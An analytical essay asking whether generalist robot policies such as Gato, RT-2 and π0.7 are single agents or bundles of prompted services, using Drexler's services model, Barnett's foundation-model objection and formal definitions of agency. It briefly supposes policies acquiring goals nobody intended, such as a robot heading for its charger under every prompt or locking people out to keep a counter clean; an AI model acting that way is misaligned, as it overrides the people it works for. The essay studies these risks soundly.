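# Are task-conditioned generalist policies single agents or bundles of prompted services?

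## What these policies are and what the question asks

A task-conditioned policy is a neural network that chooses actions for a robot or video game character based on what it observes and a description of the task. The same network can fold laundry or make coffee, depending on what someone asks for. Gato, an early example that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022, covered 604 tasks. Most general-purpose robots of 2026 run on a later family, the vision-language-action models (VLAs). These are networks trained first on images and text, then to output robot movements.

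People disagree about whether to describe such a network as a single agent that takes orders or as a bundle of skills that a user calls up one at a time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks for clients, rather than as one mind with its own aims. On this account, a system optimised for bounded, time-limited tasks need not have the open-ended goals that would give it reason to preserve itself or gather resources. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems with those tendencies, so whether it applies to generalist policies may depend on whether they are single agents or providers of services.

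### Policies, episodes and prompts

In robotics, a policy is a rule that takes in observations and returns actions. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over actions, π(a | o), where a is the action and o the observation. Adding a task description g gives π(a | o, g). In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) makes the policy depend on the whole history of observations and actions so far, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), since a single camera image seldom shows everything that matters. The symbol o can stand for as much of that history as the network receives. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to success, failure or timeout. Zhu assumes that g stays fixed within an episode and may change between episodes.

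A robot stands at a kitchen counter with a dirty mug on its left and a sponge on its right. Its arm should go left if the task is to put the mug in the sink, and right if the task is to wipe the counter. The camera image is the same in both cases, so a policy of the form π(a | o), which chooses actions from the image alone, could do no better than always go the same way or pick a side at random. To choose correctly, the policy also needs a prompt, meaning whatever tells it the task. The prompt can be a sentence, a picture of the desired result or a recorded demonstration.

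These policies mostly learn by imitation. In the standard method, behaviour cloning, developers collect recordings of people or programs doing the tasks, then adjust the network's parameters to maximise Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g), summed over every recorded action. This makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible together, given the situation hₜ and the task g at each step. Zhu points out that this objective measures agreement with the demonstrations, not whether the task was completed. It therefore specifies no outcome for the network to bring about. The trained network might still have goals, because the people it imitates had them, and copying goal-directed behaviour might require something that works like a goal.

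### How Gato works

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe Gato as a single transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, with 1.2 billion parameters. A transformer processes sequences of tokens, small pieces of data in a standard form, so the researchers first converted all their data into tokens. They split text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000 and images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They represented button presses as whole numbers. They sorted joint angles and motor torques, which vary continuously, into 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 upwards to avoid overlap with the text tokens. Each episode then became one long sequence, with the observation tokens for each moment followed by a separator and the action tokens. The same network processes these episodes and the text of web pages, which is also a sequence of tokens.

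About 85% of Gato's training mixture was control data. Most of this was recordings of specialist programs that had been trained by trial and error on one environment or a small group of environments, though Gato itself never received a reward. Reed and colleagues found it effective to keep only episodes that scored at least 80% of what the expert could achieve.

During training the network predicts each token from the ones before it, as a language model does. The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, counts only some of these predictions:

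Loss = −Σᵢ mᵢ · log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

Here sᵢ is the token at position i, and the mask mᵢ is 1 if that token is text or a recorded action and 0 otherwise. Camera images and joint readings are therefore inputs that Gato was not trained to predict. It was trained to predict what an expert would do next, though it may also have learned something about what the camera would show after a move.

This sequence contains no task label. Reed and colleagues instead supplied g by example, putting a prompt before 25% of the sequences in each training batch. Each prompt came from an episode in which the same specialist performed the same task. Half of the prompts came from the end of the episode, where the blocks are already stacked or the character has reached its target, so these prompts showed the goal. The other half came from random points in the episode. The remaining 75% of sequences had no prompt,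 and the network had to predict the actions from the sequence alone.

To use Gato, an operator prompts it with the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration. The software converts an observation from the environment into tokens and appends them to the sequence. Gato then outputs an action one token at a time, and the software turns those tokens into a button press or a torque. The environment moves on a step and returns a new observation, and the loop repeats until the episode ends. Gato's context window, the stretch of sequence it can take into account, holds only 1,024 tokens. One image can take more than a hundred, so in some environments the window covers just a few moments. The default prompt comes from the start of a demonstration, although half the training prompts came from the end. This seems to have made little difference, since early experiments with other kinds of prompt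 gave very similar results.

A prompt matters only where several tasks look alike. The screen of an Atari game already identifies the game, so a demonstration adds little. But in Meta-World, a set of some fifty tasks for one simulated robot arm, the body and the format of the readings stay the same from task to task. Such cases also carry the risk of what Reed and colleagues call self-delusion. Gato's input includes its own past actions. In training, those actions came from an expert working on a definite task, so they were good evidence of what the task was. In use, they are the network's own samples. If the network happens to move the arm towards the wrong object, that movement counts as evidence that the object is the target, and the next actions continue towards it. A demonstration at the start of the input identifies the task before the network acts. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent*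 (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, shows the prompt as optional in its diagram of the control loop.

Gato's tests on a real robot arm show how far the scene alone can determine the task. The arm needed a command twenty times a second, so Reed and colleagues cut the context to a length of 1, which seems to leave no room for a demonstration. Gato could still stack blocks, because every stacking episode in its original training data had the red block going onto the blue one. To get it to stack blue on green, the researchers collected 500 new demonstrations and trained the network further instead of prompting it. It then did far better than a network trained on the new task from scratch. Early tests in new environments also found no significant gain from a prompt over no prompt, which Reed and colleagues attribute to the model's short context window. Gato's prompt therefore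 mainly selected among tasks the network had already learned in training.

### How a vision-language-action model works

VLAs mostly take their task from a sentence instead of a demonstration. The first model called a VLA was Google's RT-2, from July 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) describes a test in which researchers set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside framed photos of celebrities and gave the instruction "move coke can to Taylor Swift". RT-2 received the instruction with an image from the robot's camera and returned eight numbers, which the robot read as a command for where to move the gripper, how to turn it and how far to open it. After the arm moved a few inches, RT-2 received the same instruction with a new image and returned new numbers. A task could take dozens of these rounds. The robot data did not include Taylor Swift,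 and the link between her name and face came from the text and images in RT-2's earlier training.

On this description, the continuity came mostly from the can's new position, a few inches further along the counter, and from the software that kept sending the same sentence. Very little of it came from the model.

Almost all current VLAs have the same parts, according to *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field. A vision encoder turns each camera image into a few hundred tokens. A vision-language backbone, with 2 to 7 billion parameters in the typical open model, processes those tokens together with the instruction. An action output then produces the movement. RT-2 wrote its actions as tokens through the backbone's ordinary text output. Most newer generalist models add a smaller network, the action expert, which refines random noise into a smooth trajectory in a few steps.

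*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this newer type from the company Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million belong to the action expert. The expert outputs actions in chunks of 50. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and by then the network has computed a new chunk from newer images. Most of the company's robots take 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second and the robot follows it for at most half a second. The network also receives up to six past frames from each camera, one second apart. Whatever connects the steps of a longer job, such as clearing a kitchen, has to come from the state of the room, the prompt or some other component.

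The prompt in π0.7 can include the overall task, the current subtask, generated images of how the scene should look a few seconds from now, a target speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a label for whether the robot makes a mistake. Ai and colleagues included the last two because they trained the model on failed and clumsy episodes as well as good ones, and labeled each episode accordingly. At run time they always set quality to 5 and mistakes to false. So the prompt specifies how well the task should be done, and the same weights can produce both skilled and clumsy performance. I think this is weak evidence against the view that the network wants the task done.

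Nothing in this loop changes the weights. A robot that drops a cup on Monday runs the same network on Tuesday, unless the maker trains a new version and installs it. Experience can still shape a new version through its training data, which for π0.7 included episodes that earlier models had produced during testing. Drexler made the same observation about AI in general, that learning and acting are separate in a way they aren't in people, and that each released version can be a fixed piece of software.

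The backbone need not be specific to robots. *ScaleVLA* (2026) freezes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a vision-language model with 552 billion parameters, and trains only a new action head and the layers connecting it to the model. Nearly all the weights in the resulting robot policy are also used to answer questions in a chat window.

### Weights, instances and systems

That case makes it hard to say what "the policy" refers to, so three things need separate names. The weights are the trained parameters, a file of numbers. An instance is one running copy of the weights. A system is an instance together with its memory, planner and robot. If a hundred warehouses each run one robot on the same file, there is one set of weights but a hundred instances and a hundred systems.

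Writers on chatbots have drawn similar distinctions. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what the word "I" could refer to in a chatbot's output. It distinguishes the underlying model from the running process, and all the concurrent copies from the one that serves a particular user. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues instead for a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) prefers the model as it runs on a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds the case of an agent whose weights, instructions and context all change over time. A robot policy usually has no conversation to serve as the thread. The nearest counterpart is the episode, but the network may receive only the last few seconds of it.

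For robots, the line between instance and system matters most. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 includes a VLA that converts vision and language into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, talks with people, plans the steps and tracks progress until the task is done. Parada describes this model, not the VLA, as the one that "acts as our agent". It is an orchestrator, which holds the overall objective and sends subtasks to a policy one at a time. It can hand the movements to any given VLA (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*), so the policy is replaceable. The statement "the robot remembered what it was doing" can therefore be true of the system but false of the policy inside it. But the planner and the policy are not always so distinct. Ai and colleagues can train π0.7 further on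 records of human coaching to make a planner that sends subtasks to π0.7.

### Three questions

Asking whether a policy is one agent or a bundle of services runs together three questions, and the evidence for each is different.

One question is whether the tasks use the same internal parts. A large network stored as a single file of weights could still have nearly separate circuits for folding and for pouring, or it could use the same representation of "grasp" for both. Evidence can come from testing whether training on one task improves or worsens another (transfer and interference), and from inspecting the network itself.

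Another concerns goals. Suppose someone puts a box between the arm and the mug, and the arm goes round it. The policy has then pursued a goal, but the goal came from the prompt, and a good service provider would do the same. The policy's own goal would be one that it pursued across many tasks and that the prompt didn't supply. For example, the policy might have such a goal if the robot moved towards the charger during every job, whatever the prompt.

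The remaining question is whether anything persists between episodes. Something persists in the relevant sense if one episode changes it and a later one depends on it. A memory file, an unfinished plan or updated weights would count, but weights reused unchanged would not. The most important case for safety is a goal that continues to guide behaviour after the episode in which it was set.

A policy could score high on any one of these and low on the others. Machine translation, Drexler's example, benefits from broad knowledge and can use the same internal representations for many languages, yet each translation is a bounded job from which the system retains nothing. A warehouse controller that keeps a job list for weeks and starts a separate program for each job has persistence but almost no shared machinery. The robot that heads for the charger could lose all its memory after every episode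 and still do it again the next day, because the tendency would be stored in its weights.

A unitary agent is a single system that pursues its own goals across tasks and over time, which requires more than using the same machinery for every task. The answer also depends on whether the question is about the policy alone or the whole system. As designed, the policies in RT-2 and π0.7 cannot carry a goal from one episode to the next, but adding an orchestrator with a memory can give the whole system that ability without changing their weights.

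## How far the policies fit Drexler's description of a service

Drexler's report defines a service as a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. A vision module that finds the edge of the road for a car's planning software therefore provides a service. The definition covers what a system does and for whom but leaves open how it works inside, so "service" is not the opposite of "agent". Drexler took this separation of function from implementation from software engineering, where programmers first settle what a component has to do and then look for a way to build it.

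Agents fit this definition. Drexler describes them as one class of product that provides services, and he treats self-driving cars as agents. A self-driving car perceives, plans and acts in the physical world, and it also provides a service by taking a passenger to an address. He contrasts services with a single autonomous system that contains general abilities, modifies itself and pursues its own goals in the world at large. Some of that system's actions might serve no client, and Drexler finds it more natural to describe those actions in terms of goals and utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it.

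A policy that puts a mug in the sink because someone asked it to is therefore a service provider, whether or not we also call it an agent. Drexler denies in two passages of the report that there is a sharp boundary between services and the dangerous kind of agent, and in another he warns that several services working together might start to behave like an agent that nobody meant to build.

Almost any useful machine meets a definition this broad, so we learn little from the fact that Gato and the VLAs do. But Drexler also made testable claims about what service providers would be like, how developers would build them and what they would be unable to do, and some of those claims turned out to be false.

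### Five assumptions about advanced AI

In section 5.6 of the report, Drexler lists five assumptions that people tend to carry over from living things to advanced AI: that AI systems will exist as individuals, learn from their own experience, develop by modifying themselves, exist continuously and pursue goals in the world. He pairs each assumption with an alternative closer to engineering practice: systems of coordinated components, pooled training data, construction and updating by developers, copies that start on demand, and specific tasks. Drexler wrote the list to criticize how other people think about AI, but it can also serve as a test. The table applies it to Gato and to π0.7, the VLA from Physical Intelligence.

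| Assumption | Does it hold for Gato? | Does it hold for π0.7? |
|---|---|---|
| Exists as an individual | Partly: one undivided network, but any number of copies | Partly: several modules, but every task uses all of them |
| Learns from its own experience | No: it learned from recordings, mostly of specialist programs | No: it learned from pooled episodes |
| Modifies itself | No | No, though episodes from earlier models help to train later ones |
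| Exists continuously | No: its context holds 1,024 tokens | No: its input reaches back a few seconds |
| Pursues goals in the world | Not by design | Not by design |

Individual existence is the hardest to score because it has two parts. An animal is undivided, and there is only one of it. Gato is undivided too, since its developers built no separate parts for playing Atari games and stacking blocks. But any number of copies can run at once, and Drexler says AI instances begin when a file is downloaded, whereas animals are born. π0.7 does have separate modules, but each handles a stage of processing rather than a task, so folding a shirt and making coffee both use all of them. Drexler described systems like this when discussing end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system at once on its final output. Such a system has distinct components, but they don't correspond to tasks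 that a user would recognise.

Both policies clearly fit Drexler's description of a service in how they learn. Drexler's model was the self-driving fleet. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and the experience of all of them fed one central development process. If N machines contribute to the same training set, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time, and the cost of training per machine falls by the same factor. Each machine also makes fewer errors. Suppose a hundred robots run one policy and the first to meet an unfamiliar door handle breaks it. If the maker corrects the policy before a second robot meets such a handle, each robot had a one in a hundred chance of making the error. Gato does adapt a little within an episode, since a demonstration in its context can change what it does, but the adaptation disappears when the demonstration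 leaves the context.

Self-modification is nearly as clear, because neither policy changes its own weights. π0.7 complicates this slightly because it was trained on episodes from earlier models. Drexler allowed that people may reasonably call a process self-modification when new code automatically replaces old code and it is convenient to regard the whole process as internal to the system. As long as the maker trains and installs each version, the process lies outside the policy. If a company automated collecting episodes, training and installing new versions, it would have built something closer to a self-modifying system, but that system would be the company's whole pipeline.

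Very little carries over inside either policy, even when a robot works through an entire shift without shutting down. Adding an orchestrator with a memory would change the system's score for continuity but not the policy's.

Goals matter most for safety, but the assessment of them here is based only on how the policies were designed. Both policies act on their surroundings, which a translation program does not, but Drexler's distinction is between performing a specific task and pursuing goals beyond it. The developers trained both policies on bounded episodes, with no objective that extended across episodes. The networks could still have learned such an objective, since training can produce tendencies nobody intended.

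The other four scores don't help with this. The robot that heads for its charger whatever the prompt could score like a service provider on learning, self-modification and continuity, and a spam filter would get the same three scores. The list distinguishes the policies from animals quite well, but it can't distinguish a harmless service from a unitary agent that runs on demand.

### One network where Drexler expected many

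Drexler expected different kinds of services to come from largely distinct systems. The examples in section 3.6 include translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy, each with its own system that would call on narrower services. This was a fair description of the field in 2019, when different networks recognised faces, classified images and played Go. Drexler thought it would be surprising if one network architecture proved best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French.

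In one passage, Drexler comes close to describing Gato, as an example of what developers would probably not build. He imagined a single system that developers train end to end for conversation, driving, AI research and much more, and asked what inputs, outputs and objectives could possibly train each task well. Networks at the time had trouble transferring skills even between similar games, so he questioned why training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks would offer a compelling advantage. Training a general system to draw on separate resources seemed more promising to him, such as one for vehicle dynamics and another for predicting what people on the road will do.

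Three years later, Gato represented all its inputs and outputs as tokens, which resolved that part of the question. It is weaker evidence about the advantage, because developers first had to train the specialist programs that it copied. The division of labour that Drexler expected remained, but in the production of training data. VLAs are harder to fit to the 2019 account, because much of what they can do comes from a backbone that nobody trained for robots.

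In Section 8.3 of the report, Drexler makes a stronger prediction. If developers optimise a system for one task and penalise its use of memory and computation, optimisation will remove whatever abilities the task does not need, because every ability uses those resources. Stronger optimisation would therefore make a system narrower, and in this respect safer. He gives the example of a race car, which cannot carry a busload of passengers, and a bus, which will never set a land speed record. Likewise, an efficient translation system would never plan a route for a vehicle. Elsewhere he says that abilities far from a system's task, such as theorem proving in a vision system, will be "reliably absent".

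VLAs turned out broader than the services Drexler described. RT-2 could recognise Taylor Swift, which few robot tasks require, and ScaleVLA's backbone also serves as a chatbot.

The argument is valid, but its premises don't hold for these systems. It applies when developers optimise a system for one bounded task, but they optimise a generalist policy for hundreds, none of which is off-task. It also assumes that keeping unneeded abilities takes more resources than removing them. When a backbone arrives already trained, removing its knowledge of faces takes extra work, while leaving it in takes only some computation at run time. That computation matters for a robot that needs fresh commands many times a second, and it pushes makers towards smaller networks. But developers have still built a policy as large as ScaleVLA, so this pressure hasn't forced them to strip the networks down to the task.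 Drexler did point out that developers need not use market prices in the calculation and could deliberately penalise extra abilities, which a robot maker could still do.

The classification matters for safety because several of the report's safety measures depend on having distinct systems. These measures include training specialists on focused material, testing each component separately and combining specialists for larger jobs. Drexler recognized that if end-to-end training of very broad black-box systems proved both efficient and effective, advanced AI might lack the points of control that separate components provide. A generalist policy has this problem in practice. When one set of weights handles both folding and pouring, retraining it to pour better may change how it folds, so the maker has to test both again. Other measures from the report still work, such as keeping the weights fixed,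 limiting what information reaches the network and restarting it between episodes.

### Broad skills and narrow tasks

The 2019 account was less committed to narrow systems than section 8.3 suggests. In section 21, Drexler discusses a Google translation model that handled 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, the same number as a model for a single pair. Its quality came reasonably close to that of the best single-pair models. The researchers found that the network encoded sentences with the same meaning similarly, whatever the language, and encoded sentences with different meanings quite differently. One network thus performed a dozen tasks with shared machinery, and Drexler presented it as a model example of a service.

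The report also allows services to differ greatly in breadth. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, with similar tasks close together and each service as a tile that covers part of it. A translator for one pair of languages is a small tile, and a household robot that folds, pours and wipes would be a large one. π0.7 fits this picture comfortably. ScaleVLA fits less well because its backbone covers both kitchen work and general conversation, which Drexler expected different systems to cover.

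On Drexler's account, the translator is safe because its task is only to translate the sentence it is given, however much history or chemistry it knows. Drexler thought many other tasks would follow the same pattern, including driving, where broad knowledge would be useful and not threatening in itself, but he left open how far the pattern extends.

A robot policy departs from the pattern in one respect. Each movement of an arm changes what the camera sees next, whereas translating a sentence does not change the next sentence. The policy therefore steers its surroundings, and whether its job is bounded depends on what people ask it to steer towards. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, remarking around 1990 that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify converting all available resources into chess-playing machinery. A bounded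 task therefore needs limits on time, resources and side effects as well as a narrow subject. "Wipe the counter", with a timeout, has such limits. Without them, a sufficiently capable system told to "keep the counter as clean as possible" might have reason to lock the kitchen door to keep people out. In current policies, the episode sets the limits, whatever the wording of the prompt.

Section 7 deals with an objection that applies directly to robots. Tasks in homes and workplaces are often ill-defined and open-ended, and learning them may take exploration, imagination and imitation of people. Some researchers thought this conflicted with a model of focused skills and bounded goals. Drexler replied by separating human-like skills from human-like goals. People have life goals, but a system would not acquire such goals simply by learning bounded tasks, even an unlimited range of them. In his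 view, the contrary intuition comes from creatures that evolved under competition and learn from their own lives.

This reply fits Gato and π0.7 well, since both learned mainly by imitating bounded episodes. But it only gives a reason to think that one route to lasting goals is missing, and the policies could have acquired such goals in another way. If every demonstration ended with the arm returning to a rest position, a policy might learn to return there under any prompt, even when told to hold still. That would be a tendency of the policy's own, though a very modest one. Drexler also warned that flexible action in the physical world brings its own risks, from industry to the battlefield, even where the goals are bounded.

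### Barnett's objection and the 2023 revision

Drexler published the report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI presented GPT-2, one of the early large language models. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler had overlooked foundation models, large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Barnett read the report as describing developers who train a separate model from scratch for each task, starting with the tasks that are cheapest to automate, but he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this.

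Barnett illustrated the difference with invented figures. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to automate any one task from scratch. Then n tasks cost n trillion dollars, and automation spreads slowly from the most profitable tasks to the least. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. Then n tasks cost (999 + n) billion dollars. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Once someone has paid for the general model, training separate systems makes little economic sense.

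Barnett expected some specialisation to survive, because general models cost more to run than small ones and companies would compress models after adapting them. But most of the resulting systems would descend from a few base models, so a flaw in one base model could appear in all its descendants. VLAs follow this pattern closely, so policies that different makers build on the same backbone may inherit the same flaws.

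The objection is a little unfair to the report. Drexler did not assume that every service would start from nothing, and suggested that developers could find an existing service close to a new task and fine-tune its network (train it further on data for that task). The multilingual translator is another counterexample. In these passages, however, developers borrow from a neighbouring service. The report does not describe a common base from which they make nearly all services, and Barnett was right that this omission matters.

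Later in 2023, Drexler went back over the report section by section in light of language models. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but he conceded that language models had shown that a single general technology could provide many distinct ones. Developers could still give a general model a focused role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a prompt. He concluded that general capabilities can support focused roles and even make specialisation easier.

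The revision made a further concession on section 13, where Drexler had argued in 2019 that packing every ability into a single autonomous agent would add complexity for no clear benefit. It accepted that language models show how one system can hold a broad range of abilities, and that this undercuts the argument significantly, though not decisively. Drexler now also thought that general agents might be easier to build than the report had suggested, and that people would probably build them. The revision still listed robot control as one of several services that would develop alongside language models, using a variety of architectures, although RT-2 combined robot control with a language model that same year.

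The revision keeps the definition of a service, which never depended on how a system works inside, but it changes the claim about ability. The translation system in the 2019 report could not plan a route because optimisation had removed whatever it would have needed to do so, whereas a general model used as a translator does not plan one because nobody has asked it to. The revision therefore replaces a claim about what the system is with a claim about how people use it. That is a much weaker claim for a policy such as π0.7, which takes its task from a prompt, because the same weights perform a different service when the prompt changes.

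Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it changes the weights. If a laundry company trains π0.7 further only on shirts, and the new version loses some of its skill with coffee machines, the result is something like the specialised system of 2019. Drexler also meant the services model partly as advice to developers, who can follow that advice regardless of the economics of general models.

The claim about goals holds up better. It rested on the tasks being bounded, and Drexler had already argued that broad knowledge does not change that. The revision qualifies the claim, however, because a language model can play the role of a system with bounded goals or draw up plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. This probably matters less for the part of a robot policy that produces movements, because its training data consist of short physical jobs and would give it no examples to imitate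 if it were prompted to take over a warehouse. It matters more for the backbone, particularly where the same language model also serves as the orchestrator.

### Drexler's later statements

Since then Drexler has written less about individual models and more about how people combine them, a shift that had begun before the revision. In February 2023 Drexler proposed an "open agency" model, in which some AI systems propose plans and others carry them out as bounded tasks that people can oversee. In the example of planning a trip, the bounded task is making the reservations. Several generalist models could fill all of these roles.

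Drexler's later wording about goals is bolder. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces common intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example of it evolved biologically, which repeats the argument behind the five assumptions. That argument removes one reason to expect AI systems to have wants, but the title makes the stronger claim that they have none. The 2019 report did not go that far, and treated agents with open-ended goals as something people could build and might well build.

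In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an overview of two years of articles, Drexler calls AI "a resource, not a thing". He describes systems of many components as dominant and their orchestration as central, and treats "agentic" workflows as ways to organise task-focused behaviour. Robots that pair a planner with a VLA fit this description well. The slogan puzzled one commenter on *how and why to read drexler on ai*, who could not see what it meant to call intelligence a resource and not an entity, or why anyone needed a warning against confusing the two.

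For robot policies, the slogan has a fairly definite meaning if it refers to the weights. The weights of π0.7 are a resource in the sense that any number of robots can use them at once, for different jobs and different clients. The slogan is much harder to apply to a particular robot that has a body, a planner and a list of jobs for the week, because a customer who finds that robot in the kitchen on Thursday, still working through Monday's list, is dealing with a thing rather than a resource.

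## What formal definitions of agency can and cannot decide

A robot that works through a task list over several days looks like an agent, but the frozen network inside it looks more like a tool. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to replace such impressions with definitions that anyone could apply to any system. These definitions help us decide whether a policy has goals of its own. They help much less in deciding whether it is one agent or many, because the same behaviour can be described mathematically either way.

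### One policy, two descriptions

Fixing the task g in π(a | o, g) at "put the mug in the sink" gives an ordinary single-task policy, π_mug(a | o). Fixing it at "wipe the counter" gives another, π_wipe(a | o). Repeating this for every task produces a family of single-task policies, and the prompt selects one of them. The family gives every action the same probability as the original policy did, so nobody could tell the two apart by watching the robot.

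It is just as easy to write the policy as one maximiser. Let the trajectory τ be everything that happens in an episode, and let U(g, τ) measure how well τ accomplishes task g. The policy then has a single aim, to make U(g, τ) as high as possible on average. Zhu states the objective for generalist agents in this form:

max_π E [ Σₜ r_g(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here r_g is the reward for task g, sₜ is the state of the world at time t, and E is the average over all the tasks and environments the agent might encounter.

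That average is a sum with one term per task, and each term depends only on what the policy does when given that task. If J_g(π_g) is the average reward that the specialist π_g earns on task g, and p(g) is how often the task comes up, then

max_π Σ_g p(g) J_g(π_g) = Σ_g p(g) max J_g(π_g)

The left side of the formula describes one agent maximising a single quantity, and the right side describes a family of specialists, each maximising its own. The two sides are equal as long as the network can represent any combination of specialists. A small network might not be able to, and improving its folding could then make its pouring worse. Whether this happens depends on the network, and the formula does not show it.

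We also learn very little about something by calling it a maximiser. If a policy always takes the same action in the same situation, we can define U as 1 if every action in the trajectory is the one the policy would choose, and 0 otherwise. The policy then maximises U perfectly, even if its behaviour is pointless.

Drexler made a similar point about a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, such as not being circular, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. Drexler argued that this is no reason to expect every rational AI to pursue ambitious goals, because even trivial agents satisfy the conditions. Examples are an agent that never does anything and one that values all outcomes equally. An agent that acts only once can't contradict itself, because it makes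 no second choice. A fixed function, such as a text translator, can't violate the conditions either, however much it knows. A related theorem by Leonard Savage gives an agent beliefs as well as a utility function. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that one may be able to fit both even to a policy that picks every action at random.

A task-conditioned policy can meet the theorem's conditions if the description of each outcome includes the prompt. Without the prompt, a robot that moves a mug to the sink when told to and back to the counter when told to appears to prefer each place to the other. With it, "in the sink, as requested" and "in the sink, against instructions" are different outcomes, so the preferences don't conflict. Because the theorem allows such descriptions, it can't be used to distinguish an obedient robot from one that heads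 for its charger whatever the prompt.

Another of Drexler's objections to treating a group of services as one agent is that a client can deal with one of them, or with its competitor, separately. A prompt seems to give a client such access to the specialists in the family, but the client could equally well think of the prompt as an order to a single agent.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency by asking which kind of description helps an observer predict a system. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts the system's behavior from its physical make-up. One who takes the intentional stance assumes that the system has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. On this view, people are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it.

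Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. The first is a thrown stone, whose parabolic path is explained by physics but not by a desire to reach the ground. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "heat the room when it is below 20 degrees" are about equally simple. The third is a computer that plays a game, and here they add a case that matters for robots, the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Without its usual search, the network only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win" is still a far shorter guide to its moves than a list of its weights.

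An observer can therefore take the intentional stance toward a policy with frozen weights. Someone who assumes that a competent robot policy is trying to put the mug in the sink will predict its behavior better than anyone could by tracing billions of parameters. But that goal comes from the prompt, so the observer has to attribute a new one when the prompt changes. The observer could predict the robot equally well by imagining one obedient agent or a new agent for every prompt.

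Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They describe a "device" by how it responds to inputs, and an "agent" by what it is trying to achieve. The observer starts with even odds, watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions considered, and D is the same average over the device descriptions. In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. The device descriptions were tables that gave a move based on the last move and the contents of the next cell.

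When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, they were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. It was also classified as a device when it followed the walls, though an observer might say that it wanted to avoid them. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident, so skill mattered less than one might expect.

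The most relevant trial for robots is one in which the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. When each agent description allowed only one goal, the calculation strongly favoured the device explanation. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, it favoured the agent explanation by an even larger margin. Similarly, someone watching a kitchen robot without hearing its instructions might see it put away a mug, abandon a towel and start making coffee. Whether the robot seems like an agent depends on whether the observer allows for changing goals. The calculation also can't show that the changes came from a client.

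Orseau and colleagues also show why the choice between describing a system as an agent and describing it as a device can never be absolute. Suppose the observer treats every computer program as a possible device description and gives shorter programs more weight. One of these programs contains a planner and a goal, so it describes an agent as a device. The agent description can then be better by at most a fixed margin, which depends on the planner's length. They suggest that also counting each program's running time would greatly weaken this effect, but the result would still depend on the observer's starting assumptions.

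### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could look as if it were trying to stop the water. If the pipe were wider, a plumber would fetch a bigger plug, but the rock would stay the same. They therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

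*Discovering Agents* uses as its main example a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it goes left. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials, the two figures swap and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It would also start going left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice usually carried it the wrong way. An experimenter can therefore find out what the mouse wants by changing the consequences of its actions and seeing which changes make it act differently.

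A frozen policy generally fails this test. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the process of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, as an agent because it adapts, but generally not the trained policy it produces.

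For a policy that learned by imitation, the adapting system has to include people. Suppose an engineer reverses the motors of a robot arm and retrains the policy on the old recordings. It will learn the old commands, which now move the arm the wrong way. It can learn the right commands only after someone records new demonstrations or corrects the old ones. On this account, much of what looks like the policy's purpose belongs to the people and the process that produced it.

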